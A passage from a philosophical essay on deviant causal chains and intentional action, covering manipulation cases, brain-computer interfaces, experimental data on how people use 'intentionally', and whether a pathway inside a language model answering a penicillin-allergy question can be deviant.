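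Now suppose that her hands get tired, so she presses only when a lamp shows that the patient is about to move. His intention lights the lamp, she sees it and decides to press, and the signal gets through. The chain now runs through her intentions, so Peacocke's rule implies that the patient no longer raises his arm, which is hard to believe. On Bishop's rule he still raises it, because he feels how high it has gone and corrects it himself.

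But Bishop's rule can't exclude movements that are too quick for feedback, like the pianist's keystrokes. Suppose the patient intends to strike a key, and the neurophysiologist sends a single pulse that makes his finger strike it. No feedback goes to anyone, so the rule doesn't exclude the keystroke, and the movement is sensitive to what the patient intended. Bishop's definition therefore counts the keystroke as the patient's intentional action, although it was just as much up to the neurophysiologist as the raising of the arm. Bishop's reason for the rule seems better than the rule, because what matters is who decides how the body moves, and the direction of the feedback is only a common sign of this.

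Something similar can happen after a movement. In another version of Di Nucci's story about Ian and Jen, the invisible superhero does intervene and steers the bullet in mid-air exactly where Ian wanted it to go. Di Nucci says that Ian didn't kill Jen, because he did not control the shot. But Ian had as much control over the bullet as any gunman has after firing. If he didn't kill her, it seems to be because somebody else decided where the bullet would go.

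Second agents vary in how much is up to them. Buckareff allows that helpers who have pledged always to serve someone's goals are like a reliable prosthesis, and that they share responsibility with that person for what he does. This is hard to reconcile with Bishop's remark about policies, since a pledge is a policy that someone has promised to follow. Perhaps the less able a helper is to refuse, the more the movement belongs to the person helped, which would also explain why Mele's Martians are a difficult case.

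### Manipulation and ordinary determinism

Buckareff uses heteromesial chains to answer an argument about free will by the philosopher Derk Pereboom. Pereboom describes four situations in which Professor Plum decides, for selfish reasons, to murder Ms White:

1. Just before Plum starts deliberating, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish. This ensures that he will decide to kill her.
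2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't interfere afterwards.
3. A rigorous upbringing gave Plum the same tendency.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

Pereboom argues that Plum is not morally responsible in the first case, and that no case differs from the next in a way that could make him responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and that determinism therefore rules out moral responsibility.

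Buckareff replies that the first case differs from the fourth because in the first Plum doesn't even make his decision intentionally. On Buckareff's account, an agent exercises agency only if he starts with an intention of his own and guides the process until he has carried it out. Plum intends to make up his mind, but the neuroscientists guide what happens next, coming between his intention and its execution as the neurophysiologist does. Buckareff argues that determinism is irrelevant to this, since Plum would have no more control if the button only made his decision likely. In the fourth case, deterministic causes produce Plum's decision, but nobody else guides it.

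However, Plum's case is not very close to that of Peacocke's patient, because the neurophysiologist does the work of the patient's motor system, while the neuroscientists change how much Plum cares about himself and leave him to weigh his reasons. Marti, who bought hockey tickets because a hypnotist made her want to impress him, seemed to buy them on purpose. By the same standard, Plum decides on purpose, whether or not we should blame him.

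Pereboom points out that hearing that the home team lost can also make someone reason more selfishly, and that this doesn't stop him from being an agent. Buckareff answers that in this case nobody is intervening to produce a particular decision. But suppose a friend tells you the score because she knows it will put you in a bad mood and make you refuse to lend your brother the car. You still refuse on purpose. Buckareff could say that you are responding to news while Plum is responding to a button, but then the friend's intention isn't what makes the difference.

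Pereboom suggests that a machine that came into existence by chance could manipulate Plum, which raises another difficulty for Buckareff. Buckareff thinks a machine can make a chain heteromesial because it carries out its designer's intentions, but a machine with no designer carries out nobody's intentions. So he seems committed to saying that Plum decides intentionally if the machine arose by chance but not if somebody built it, even though exactly the same thing happens in Plum's head. He could reply that the machine is foreign to Plum in either case. But a prosthesis is also foreign until it becomes part of how the person works, so he would have to explain how the machine differs from a prosthesis without mentioning a second agent.

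Even if Buckareff is right about the first case, his argument doesn't cover indirect manipulation. He accepts that Pereboom could start from the second case, though he thinks Pereboom's argument gets most of its appeal from the first.

### Acting through a brain–computer interface

The brain–computer interfaces that Yashin discusses read a person's intention from outside the body, as the neurophysiologist does, but without involving a second agent. In his examples, the user picks out an icon on a screen by looking at it. One pattern of brain activity then selects the icon for moving, and another deletes it. For some paralysed people, such devices may be the only way to do much at all. It is implausible that these people never act when they use them, so the failure of the neurophysiologist's patient to act can't be due simply to something outside his body reading his intention.

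If a user has to perform a mental action, such as imagining a hand movement, to give a command, any later fault in the computer is a case of consequential deviance. Yashin argues that practised users can skip this step. One paralysed woman with 96 electrodes in her motor cortex reported that she could control a robotic arm "automatically". Yashin acknowledges that the evidence consists of a few such reports, but they suggest that selecting an icon could be as basic an action as raising an arm.

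In three of Yashin's cases, a user intends to select an icon and the interface selects it:

- **The blink.** The interface is about to miss the command, but the user blinks by accident. The blink disturbs the recording in a way that makes the interface read the command correctly.
- **The two errors.** The software makes a mistake in reading the command, and another mistake happens to cancel it.
- **The randomiser.** The interface works perfectly, but its designer has added a module that sometimes swaps one command for the other. This time the module should have swapped them, but it fails to do so.

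Yashin says that the chain is deviant in the first two cases and that the user acts in the third. Brand's requirement of directness does not exclude the blink, because the user's intention starts the process and doesn't cause the blink. Yashin thinks that accounts requiring sensitivity or continuous guidance have a worse problem. The interface can only select or delete, so small changes in the intention make no difference, and each operation is over too quickly to guide. These accounts would therefore imply that nobody acts with such an interface, even when it works. Theories based on evolved functions don't apply to the interface, because it did not evolve. Yashin therefore prefers accounts like Shepherd's, which depend on whether a causal route works reliably.

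The objection to sensitivity seems hasty. The interface resembles the artificial hand that can only open or close completely. When the interface works normally, the user would have deleted the icon if he had intended to.

The same question helps with the blink. If the disturbed recording would have made the interface select the icon whichever command the user had in mind, he didn't select it intentionally. But if the blink made the signal clearer, so that the interface would have read either command correctly, it is much less obvious that he failed to act. Yashin says only that the interface would not have selected the icon if the user had not intended it to, which is compatible with both versions.

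Yashin also concludes from the other two cases that we have to decide where the system that enables the user to act ends, because the two errors occur inside it while the randomiser interferes from outside. A simpler explanation is that the randomiser failed to do anything, so the command went through in the normal way. This makes it like the case of the climber whose hidden watcher never uses the device. To test whether the boundary matters, we can suppose that the randomiser changes "select" to "delete" and then accidentally changes it back, just as the two errors do. It is hard to believe that the user acts if these changes happen in an added module but not if they happen in the original software.

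### The verdicts compared

In the table below, "yes" means that the agent acts intentionally. The climber in the second column intends to let go now, and then panics. The neurophysiologist's patient intends to raise his arm slowly, and the user of the interface blinks. Several verdicts come from applying an account to a case that its author never discussed.

| Account | Nervous climber | Climber with tuned nerves | Neurophysiologist's patient | User who blinks |
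|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directness (Brand) | No: nerves come between intention and movement | No: dread comes between intention and movement | No: another person's decision comes between intention and movement | Yes: the intention starts the process and doesn't cause the blink |
| Sensitivity (Peacocke) | No: his hands open fully whatever he intends | Yes: his grip follows his intention | No, but only because of the added rule about other people's intentions | Yes if the interface would also have read "delete" correctly, otherwise no |
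| Sensitivity and feedback (Bishop) | No: his hands open fully whatever he intends | Yes: his grip follows his intention and any feedback goes to him | No: the feedback goes to the neurophysiologist | Yes if the interface would also have read "delete" correctly, otherwise no |
| Guidance (Frankfurt) | No: he could not have stopped his hands | Yes if he could have stopped them | Unclear: he could stop his arm only through somebody else | No: the operation is over before he could correct it |
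| Reliable control (Shepherd) | Probably no: panic would not free a tangled rope | Yes if the tuning lasts, unclear if it lasts a second | No if this is a single favour, perhaps yes if the help is dependable | No: blinks don't usually help the interface |
| Goals (Sehon) | No: his hands would have opened even if he had needed to unclip a latch | Yes if his dread would also have made him unclip a latch | Yes: his arm would have done whatever his goal required | Yes if the interface would also have deleted the icon to serve his goal |

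The table has no row for Davidson because he offers no test for whether a causal chain is of the right kind. Anyone who follows him, or who treats action as basic, has to judge each case directly.

The accounts agree about the nervous climber and disagree most about the patient. But a philosopher who holds one of these accounts may see the patient's case in the way that suits that account, as Sehon seems to do with the Martians, so it might help to ask people who have no theory to defend.

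### How people use "intentionally"

Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, propose that people think an agent did something intentionally if her attitude towards it caused it in the way that everyday psychology normally assumes. Her attitude is how much she values or dislikes an outcome. In everyday psychology, an agent's attitudes and beliefs normally determine how good each option seems to her, she decides on one, and her decision leads to what she does.

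The definition relies on an everyday notion of causation that comes in degrees. People readily say that lightning caused a forest fire, but not that oxygen did, although the fire needed both. According to Quillien and German, people imagine alternatives to what happened, and treat something as a cause to the extent that it and the effect vary together across those alternatives. In most of them, there is a fire if lightning strikes and no fire if it doesn't, but nearly all of them contain oxygen, with or without a fire.

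This account gives two explanations of deviance. The climber's desire doesn't take the normal route, because it affects his hands through nervousness instead of a decision. Other desires take something like the normal route but are too weakly connected to the result. In an earlier study by Joshua Knobe, Jake, a poor marksman, wants to hit the bull's-eye. His hand slips and the shot goes wild, but it still hits the bull's-eye. Only 28 per cent of people said he hit it intentionally, compared with 79 per cent when he was an expert who made a perfect shot. On this account, the poor marksman's desire is weakly connected to the hit because in most of the alternatives people can imagine, he wants to hit the target and misses.

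Quillien and German tested their proposal in six main studies, with people they recruited online. In the first, 195 people read nineteen sentences about a woman called Anne, such as "Anne was sweating" and "Anne watered her new plants". Half rated how intentional each thing was, and the rest rated how far it depended on her wanting it. The two groups' average ratings for the sentences were almost perfectly correlated (0.96).

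The second study used a case like that of Chisholm's nephew. Alice hates Bob and is driving to a shop to buy a gun to kill him when someone steps into the road. In one version she sees that it is Bob and accelerates, and in the other she doesn't recognise him and brakes too late. Bob dies in both. The third study was about people who succeed at something they thought they had almost no chance of doing, such as a bowler who believes the pins weigh 200 pounds each. The fourth used Knobe's story of a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and says he doesn't care at all that it will also harm the environment or, in another version, help it.

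In the fifth study, two committee members both vote to give a professor new computers. Mr A nearly always votes yes and Mr B nearly always votes no. The professor needs both votes in one version and only one in the other. In the sixth study, office workers have chips in their heads that can turn on the air conditioning. In one version, a worker has to make the request in thought. In the other, the chip detects that he would say yes if asked and turns it on without a request.

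The table gives average ratings of how much the agent's attitude caused the result and how intentional the result was. The scale runs from 1 to 7, except in the chairman study, which uses 1 to 9.

| Study | People | Version | Caused by attitude | Intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 201 | She recognises him and accelerates | 6.17 | 6.78 |
| | | She doesn't recognise him and brakes | 3.48 | 2.76 |
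| Unlikely successes | 66 | Three stories together | 4.88 | 4.64 |
| Chairman | 198 | Environment harmed | 7.23 | 7.26 |
| | | Environment helped | 4.42 | 3.06 |
| Committee | 133 | Both votes needed: Mr A | 4.58 | 5.22 |
| | | Both votes needed: Mr B | 5.57 | 5.67 |
| | | One vote needed: Mr A | 4.95 | 5.39 |
| | | One vote needed: Mr B | 4.20 | 4.83 |
| Chips | 263 | Worker thinks the request | 5.22 | 5.26 |
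| | | Chip detects what he wants | 4.64 | 3.15 |

The committee study is the best evidence that judgements about causes influence judgements about intentions. Theories of how people judge causes predict that an unusual vote will seem more important when the professor needs both votes, and less important when she needs only one. People's ratings of how intentionally each man gave her the computers changed in the same way. A general tendency to see unusual behaviour as more intentional would not explain this, because Mr B's vote was unusual in both versions. But the differences are small, about half a point on a seven-point scale.

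### Do deviant reasons really cause the result?

Deviant cases are counterexamples to the simple causal theory only if the agent's reasons cause the result. The ratings for Alice seem to cast doubt on this assumption. When she runs Bob over by accident, people rate her desire to kill him at an average of 3.48 as a cause of his death, slightly below the middle of the scale. A defender of the simple theory could say that her desire hardly caused his death in the ordinary sense of "cause", so the theory doesn't imply that she killed him intentionally.

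One answer is that Davidson doesn't use "cause" in this graded way. Oxygen is a cause of the fire, even if mentioning it would be odd. Similarly, if Alice had not wanted to kill Bob, she would not have been on that road, so her desire is among the causes of his death. The defender could adopt the everyday notion instead, but then whether someone's desire caused what she did would depend partly on which alternatives people happen to imagine.

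A more important answer is that the result doesn't extend to the climber, whom Quillien and German did not test. People rate Alice's desire low because it was a coincidence that Bob crossed the road just then. The climber's case need not involve a coincidence. If he is so nervous that wanting to drop his partner would nearly always make him lose his grip, his desire and the loosening go together in most of the ways things could have gone. On Quillien and German's theory, people should then rate his desire as a strong cause. This is presumably why they explain his case by the unusual route instead. The result therefore mainly threatens cases that depend on luck, such as the nephew and perhaps the pigs.

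The study of the chips also shows that people can accept that a desire caused something and still deny that the person did it intentionally, which is exactly the combination of judgements the argument from deviance depends on. When the chip acts without a request, people rate the worker's desire at 4.64 as a cause but rate intention at only 3.15.

But this study doesn't settle what people would say about Peacocke's patient, or about Yashin's user when he blinks, because both have formed an intention and the worker whose chip acts by itself hasn't decided anything. The worker who thinks the request is more like an ordinary user of an interface, and his average of 5.26 suggests people are fairly willing to say he acts through the chip.

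The definition also includes little about what should happen after a decision. The normal route leads from a decision to a movement, but so does the route in Keil's version of the climber. Quillien and German can say that nervousness is not part of the normal route, which seems right. But everyday psychology includes no detailed picture of how a decision moves a hand, so we can't use it to decide about the climber with tuned nerves.

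### What the ratings cannot settle

Quillien and German consider whether people infer causes from intentions rather than the reverse. Someone who has concluded that Alice didn't kill Bob intentionally may be reluctant to say that her desire caused his death. Everyone in that study answered both questions, but the order of the questions made no difference. The committee and chips cases count against this explanation, because ratings in the committee case follow a pattern that theories of causal judgement predict, and ratings of causation and intention diverge in the chips case.

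The influence of moral judgement is harder to separate out. If Jake aims at his aunt instead of a target, and kills her with an equally lucky shot, most people say that he killed her intentionally. Quillien and German admit that current theories of causal judgement don't clearly predict this, since his bad motive should make his desire seem more of a cause but his luck should make it seem less of one. The difference between people's judgements about the aunt and the bull's-eye may be better evidence of when they want to blame someone than of what it is to act.

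Even a perfect account of how people use "intentionally" would not settle what separates acting for a reason from being caused by one. Quillien and German say that they are defining the everyday concept, not intentional action itself. The everyday concept also covers more than acting for a reason. People say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but he started the programme for the profit, and the harm was neither his aim nor a reason for him to start it. To find out how people distinguish the reason someone acted on from the reasons he merely had, researchers would need to ask them why Larry went to the barber's, as well as whether he went there intentionally.

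## Whether a pathway inside a neural network can be deviant

Suppose a nurse tells a language model that her patient is allergic to penicillin and asks whether he can take amoxicillin. The model advises against it. This is the right answer, because amoxicillin is a penicillin.

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength, called weights. Training sets the weights, and each new input then produces a temporary pattern of activity in the units. The patient's allergy is an *input feature*, a property of the input that the network represents in this activity. We can imagine two ways in which it might lead to the advice:

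- On the *class path*, the allergy combines with stored information that amoxicillin is a penicillin, and together they produce the advice.
- On the *caution path*, the word "allergic" raises a general caution signal, which suppresses any prescription.

The advice is correct whichever path produced it, and the nurse can't tell from the advice which one did. But the caution path resembles the climber's nerves. If she had asked about azithromycin, an antibiotic that isn't a penicillin, the class path would have allowed it and the caution path would have suppressed it. Similarly, the nervous climber's hands open completely even if he meant to give his partner only a little slack.

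The example also resembles deviant inference, in which fright rather than reasoning leads someone from two premises to the conclusion they support. The model's advice is a kind of conclusion, and on the caution path it doesn't come from the facts that support it.

### Paths that are wrong in other ways

As described, the caution path would also have suppressed amoxicillin if the patient had been allergic to cats, so one could say that only the presence of *some* allergy mattered. We can bring the case closer to the climber's by supposing that penicillin allergies often appeared in the training text next to stories of people who nearly died, so that a penicillin allergy raises the caution signal and a cat allergy doesn't. What the patient is allergic to now makes a difference, just as what the climber intended made him lose his nerve. The path is still deviant, because the signal also suppresses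 azithromycin, which a penicillin allergy gives no reason to avoid.

A model that uses an irrelevant feature has a different fault, because in a deviant chain the reason does cause the output. Perhaps the nurse ended her question with "is that OK?", and in training most questions with this ending had the answer "no". The network may represent the allergy, but that representation doesn't affect its answer, just as Larry's wish for a cream soda played no part in his trip.

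An engineer could also alter the network from outside. If he has set its internal state so that it advises against every antibiotic, the allergy again makes no difference. If he reads the conversation, notices the allergy and sets the state to produce the correct advice, the allergy is a cause, but the chain runs through his decision and so is heteromesial, like that of Peacocke's patient. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (Egan 1995) describes a similar case, in which Martian scientists operate a robot by remote control. Egan says that the robot's own beliefs and desires don't cause its behaviour, and that it may not have any. On the caution path, by contrast, everything happens inside the network.

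It is less clear that the caution path differs from acting for a poor reason. A doctor who hears "allergic" and refuses to prescribe anything has a reason, namely that the patient is allergic to something, though it is a bad reason for refusing azithromycin. A second doctor might instead panic at the word and be unable to write a prescription. To say which doctor the model resembles, we would have to know whether it has reasons at all, and which of the things stored in the network produced its advice. Some philosophers have argued that for certain networks the second question has no answer.

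### Whether one stored belief can be the cause

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon built two very small networks to make this argument. Network A had sixteen input units, four hidden units (units between input and output) and one output unit. They coded sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as strings of sixteen ones and zeros. An output near 1 meant "true" and an output near 0 meant "false". They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true sentences and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones. The trained network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

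They then trained Network B the same way, but with one more sentence, "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, but no single difference was the belief that fish have eggs.

Their argument has three steps:

1. Everyday psychology assumes that beliefs and desires are separate states with their own content, and that each can be at work on one occasion and idle on another. They call this *propositional modularity*.
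2. In Network A, many weights take part in every answer and each weight helps to store many sentences, so it makes no sense to ask whether one stored sentence caused a given answer.
3. If human memory works like Network A, then people have no beliefs of the kind that everyday psychology describes.

They illustrate the first step with two cases, one much like Larry's and one about inference. In the second, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is no longer running. He concludes that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

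Ramsey and colleagues defend only a conditional claim about human memory, and don't say whether memory works like Network A. But their second step is about networks, and it applies to the nurse's question. The model learns about the allergy from the conversation, but it must already have stored the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin. Only the class path uses this stored fact. If it made no sense to ask whether a stored fact played a part, there would be no difference between the class path and the caution path. So if the argument is right, we would lose more than the idea of deviance. We also couldn't distinguish a stored fact that produced the answer from one that was merely present, as Davidson distinguished the reason someone acted on from the reasons he merely had.

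Some critics suggested that the network's belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in its four hidden units when it processes that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last, whereas a pattern of activity disappears with the next input. For example, most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials but rarely think about it. This reply works for stored facts but not for the patient's allergy, which the model needs to represent only while it deals with the nurse's question.

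Other critics identified the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. The reply is that the same weights underlie all these dispositions, so we can't say that one was causally active while another was not.

Ramsey and colleagues concede that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone found that such networks store sentences separately in some hidden way. We can doubt that the argument covers current language models even if nobody shows this for Network A. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that researchers who traced the steps inside a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, found that it answered some questions by combining separately stored facts, as the class path requires.

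Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules. From its internal activity, they could work out whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, so the network seems to represent the board in an orderly way. But Goldstein and Levinstein also report later work suggesting that it uses thousands of narrow rules to get from the board to its next move. A network can therefore represent the right facts and still use them piecemeal, so even if we found a representation of the allergy or of the drug's class, we wouldn't know which path led to the advice.

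### Egan's reply and Sehon's conclusion

Egan argues that the second step is a mistake even for Network A, because it assumes that a representation must be a separate part of the network to cause anything. She compares beliefs with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists say that the gene causes the disease, and they could be right even if the chemical structure that makes up the gene had no special place in the laws of biochemistry. Similarly, a recession can close a shop even though no single part of the economy is the recession.

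This seems right, but to tell the paths apart we also have to be able to say that one stored fact caused the advice and another didn't, even if both are spread over the same weights. We can separate them at least sometimes. Egan mentions a simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which one can add or remove a single representation even though it is spread out in this way.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to tell which beliefs caused an action without looking for separate parts. On his proposal, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and phones for help would not have phoned if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would still have phoned if she hadn't believed that cats have fur.

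Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replies that this test fails when another belief could replace the one removed. Suppose Clouseau relied only on the train. If he hadn't known about the train, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. Capraru's avocados and yogurt raise this problem for counterfactual tests of an agent's reason, and it also arises for a model that contains both paths. If we removed the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin, the caution signal might produce the same advice, even though it had no effect originally.

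By then Stich had also come to doubt the third step. Even if everyday psychology is badly wrong about beliefs, it may not follow that beliefs don't exist. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets existed.

In 1998, Scott Sehon used the 1990 argument for a different purpose. He agreed that if our brains are like Network A, beliefs and desires can't be separate causes of behaviour, but he denied that this would make our everyday explanations false. He concluded that these explanations don't imply that beliefs and desires are separate causes, and are therefore not causal explanations. This fits his view that we explain actions by their goals.

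Egan agrees with Sehon that everyday psychology takes no position on how the brain stores beliefs. She points out that six-year-olds are good at explaining people's actions by what they want and think, though they have no views about the brain's design. But when we say that a woman gave up smoking because she believed it was affecting her health, Egan takes the "because" to be causal. She and Sehon disagree about whether a belief must be a separate state to be a cause. Apparently it need not be separate, so Sehon's conclusion doesn't follow.

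If Sehon were right after all, we couldn't discover a model's reason by tracing a path through its weights. We would have to ask what it aimed to achieve with its advice, and therefore what it would have advised in other circumstances. We could still distinguish the two paths, because a model that aims to protect a patient from penicillin has no need to refuse azithromycin.

### Whether such systems have reasons

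Even if we can say which stored facts produced the advice, the caution path is deviant in the climber's sense only if the model can act for reasons. Goldstein and Levinstein divide this question into whether language models represent the world, for which they think there is strong evidence, and whether models are disposed to act in the stable way that beliefs and desires require, which they think remains open. Programs built on language models can now plan a long piece of software, test it and revise the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such a program wants to satisfy the user and has beliefs about the code.

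However, the user sets the program's goal, and slightly rewording a request can change what a model does. Suppose our model warns the nurse if she writes "allergic to penicillin" but not if she writes "penicillin brings him out in hives". It would be hard to believe that the model wants to keep the patient safe. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that we might treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own goals, but that wouldn't help here, because the inconsistency could occur within a single conversation.

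Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks instead at how a system learned to behave as it does, starting from Fred Dretske's theory of action. For example, a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. An internal state that occurs when red pellets are in view comes to cause pecking, partly *because* the state occurs when they are in view. On Dretske's theory, this makes the pecking an action.

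Butlin objects that AlexNet, a network that sorts images into a thousand categories, also meets these conditions. A certain pattern of activity occurs when the image shows a panda, and because it does, training makes the pattern produce the answer "panda". But AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing any goal. During training, the researchers supplied the correct answer for each image, and the network's answers didn't affect which image came next.

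In reinforcement learning, a system that learns to play a video game receives points rather than correct answers, and each move affects the situation it faces next. It can therefore learn to make a move that earns no points now but leads to a high score later. Butlin thinks a system is an agent only if its learning is sensitive in this way to the consequences of its outputs. He concludes that a language model trained only to predict the next word isn't an agent, because its predictions during training don't affect the text that comes next.

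This doesn't settle the case of the nurse's model. Developers usually train such models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding whole answers. Each word of an answer affects what the model can usefully write next, so this training seems to have the feature Butlin requires.

Something can be an agent without acting for reasons. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that some reinforcement learners can also act for reasons, namely those that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead through the possible results of their actions. For example, a medical system of this kind might work out that amoxicillin would probably give the patient a dangerous reaction, and reject it because of that. The caution path involves no such search, but the class path needn't either, since it could go straight from the drug's class to the advice. So even if searching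 ahead is enough for acting for reasons, it doesn't distinguish these two paths.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks that searching ahead is a form of goal-directed control, and that acting for reasons usually means something more demanding. Otherwise, calculations in the brain's motor system, which nobody can reflect on, might count as acting for reasons. He describes agency along five dimensions instead of asking for a single verdict:

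- goal-directedness, which at its lowest level is just seeking some states and avoiding others;
- autonomy, or the ability to start acting without a prompt and to learn from the world;
- efficacy, or the ability to affect the world without somebody else's help;
- planning; and
- intentionality, by which he means acting for reasons.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. Dung proposes that a system can act for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether there are other ways to qualify. This is a sensible account of which systems can act for reasons, but it isn't enough to determine whether they did so on a particular occasion. The climber has beliefs and can reflect on his reasons, but he still loses his grip because of nerves.

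In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models have reasons. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and a procedure then picks one, often partly at random. Keshet argues that this is not choosing, because randomness makes an output unpredictable without making anyone its author. He adds that what a model writes has meaning only because people interpret it, whereas a person's thoughts mean something to the person who has them. He argues that "reasoning" models that produce several candidate answers and select one don't choose either, since they select by likelihood or some score, not because they recognise one answer as better supported.

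Keshet is right that picking at random isn't choosing. But developers can remove the randomness by setting a model to take the most probable word every time, and the class path and the caution path would still differ. Whether a path is deviant depends on how the allergy affects the probabilities, not on how the program then picks a word. His argument about meaning is more important here. If it is correct, the model doesn't give its advice for a reason at all, so no path inside it can be deviant.

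His main concern, though, is whether models are morally responsible for what they write. Someone could agree that they aren't and still think they have simpler reasons, as Butlin thinks some reinforcement learners do. A dog may bark because it hears a stranger, but we don't hold it morally responsible for barking.

### What a path could deviate from without an agent

Some deviant chains involve no agent, as when a glass's fragility leads a machine to send it to the crusher. A path through a network could be deviant in this wider sense even if Keshet is right. We would then have to answer Keil's question, what deviant chains deviate from, without appealing to anything the agent intended. The obvious candidates are what training selected, what the designers specified, and what makes the feature relevant to the output.

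#### What training selected

On a common view in the philosophy of biology, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood in the past is why hearts exist today. Butlin, following Nicholas Shea, extends this idea to learning. Training keeps the weights that have good effects and changes the others, so parts of a network can also have functions and fail to perform them. Similarly, Goldstein and Levinstein say that training gives us a sense of "normal versus abnormal pursuit" of a goal. Dretske's theory already contains such a condition. As Butlin reports it, an output is an action only if an internal state causes it "through the route established by learning".

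This standard excludes some strange paths. Suppose training has given a model an internal state that makes it refuse requests for illegal drugs. Because of an accidental overlap in the weights, a mention of a penicillin allergy also activates this state, and the model advises against amoxicillin. Training never strengthened the link between the allergy and the refusal, so learning didn't establish the route that produced the advice.

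But the standard may fail to rule out the caution path. Suppose nearly every training question that mentioned an allergy was about a drug the patient should avoid. Suppressing prescriptions would then have produced the right answer nearly every time, and training would have strengthened the caution signal for that reason. The caution path would be the route that learning established, with nothing abnormal about it.

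A defender could say that training selected the signal for giving *correct* advice, and that it fails in this function when it suppresses azithromycin. An example from biology suggests that this is hard to establish. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how toads evolved perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, which helped them catch flies. If most of the small, dark, moving things that toads met were flies, the history of these states fits "detect flies" and "detect small, dark, moving things" equally well. Likewise, if nearly all the training questions about allergies were about unsuitable drugs, the signal's history fits both "suppress unsuitable drugs" and "suppress all drugs when there is an allergy".

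The standard also depends on a network's history, which seems wrong for judging whether a path is deviant. Butlin accepts that a network trained to copy an agent's behaviour exactly would not itself be an agent, because it has the wrong history. That may be true of agency, but suppose two networks have identical weights, one through training and the other by chance. The allergy would lead to the advice through the same steps in both, so it is hard to see how the path could be deviant in only one of them.

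#### What the designers specified

Keshet says that a thermometer showing the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, not mistaken. It falls short of a standard that its makers and users set. We could judge a path through a network the same way, by asking whether it works as the designers intended.

This makes the question easy to answer if the designers specified how the model should reach its advice. If they required it to check the drug's class, the caution path breaks that rule. But the people who train networks usually specify the outputs, not how the network should produce them. In a passage that Ramsey and colleagues quote, Paul Smolensky writes that nobody specifies what values the hidden units should have, even during training. If the specification covers only the advice, the caution path meets it on questions about amoxicillin and violates it on questions about azithromycin. The model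 is therefore unreliable, but that doesn't show that anything was wrong with the path that led to the correct advice.

The designers could still look at the path afterwards and say they didn't mean the model to work that way, much as Keil's gunman does when he hears about the pigs. But designers can approve of a path for bad reasons. A drug company might want its model to advise against amoxicillin and recommend the company's own antibiotic whenever a patient has any allergy. The path would then be what the designers intended, even though the model would give the same advice to a patient with a cat allergy.

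#### What makes the feature relevant

A penicillin allergy is relevant to amoxicillin because amoxicillin is a penicillin. According to the third standard, a path from a feature to an output is deviant if it doesn't depend on whatever makes the feature support the output. The class path depends on the drug's class. The caution path is deviant by this standard because it would have led to the same advice even if amoxicillin had belonged to some other class.

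Martin Davies, whom Egan discusses, offers a way to make this more exact. He asks when a general pattern in a system's inferences reflects how the system works inside, and not only the results it produces. He answers that a single mechanism must explain all the inferences that fit the pattern, and must take the system from input to output "in accordance with" the pattern. For the nurse's model, the pattern is that the model advises against any drug in a class the patient is allergic to.

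Davies was explaining what it takes to have a concept, and his condition needs two changes before it can serve as a test of deviance. The caution signal is also a single mechanism that explains every piece of advice that fits the pattern, since it suppresses every drug, in the class or not. We therefore have to add that the mechanism must not give the same advice for drugs outside the class.

Davies's condition is also too strict in requiring a single mechanism. Suppose a model has no general grasp of drug classes but has learned a list of drugs to avoid with each allergy, and amoxicillin is on the list for penicillin. The model might use a separate mechanism for each entry and so fail the condition. But a nurse who had memorised such a list would surely be acting on the patient's penicillin allergy when she withheld amoxicillin, so the model's path doesn't seem deviant either. The condition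 is even harder to meet for networks that spread their representations over many units. In networks Smolensky describes, the pattern for coffee in a cup resembles the pattern for coffee in a jar but isn't identical to it, so there may be no single state that stands for coffee in every inference about it. We should ask only whether the path depends on the relevant fact, not whether the network always uses the same part for it.

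The table below compares the three standards on three paths that lead to the correct advice about amoxicillin, assuming that training strengthened the caution signal and the list. "Yes" means that the path is deviant.

| Standard | Caution signal | Memorised list | Accidental link to refusing illegal drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training selected | No: training strengthened it for its results | No: training strengthened it for its results | Yes: training never strengthened the link |
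| What the designers specified | Yes if they required a check of the drug's class | Yes if they required a check of the drug's class | Yes if they required a check of the drug's class |
| What makes the feature relevant | Yes: the drug's class makes no difference | No: the list depends on the allergy and the drug | Yes: the drug's class makes no difference |

The relevance standard gives the most plausible answers and is the closest to what philosophers have said about the climber. Peacocke and Schlosser required that a movement depend on the content of the intention behind it. The relevance standard similarly requires that an output depend on what makes the feature a reason for it, so it shares some of the problems of their accounts. If a caution signal were so finely tuned that it suppressed only penicillins, it would be like the climber's tuned nerves, and it would be hard to say why it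 wasn't just another way of checking the drug's class.

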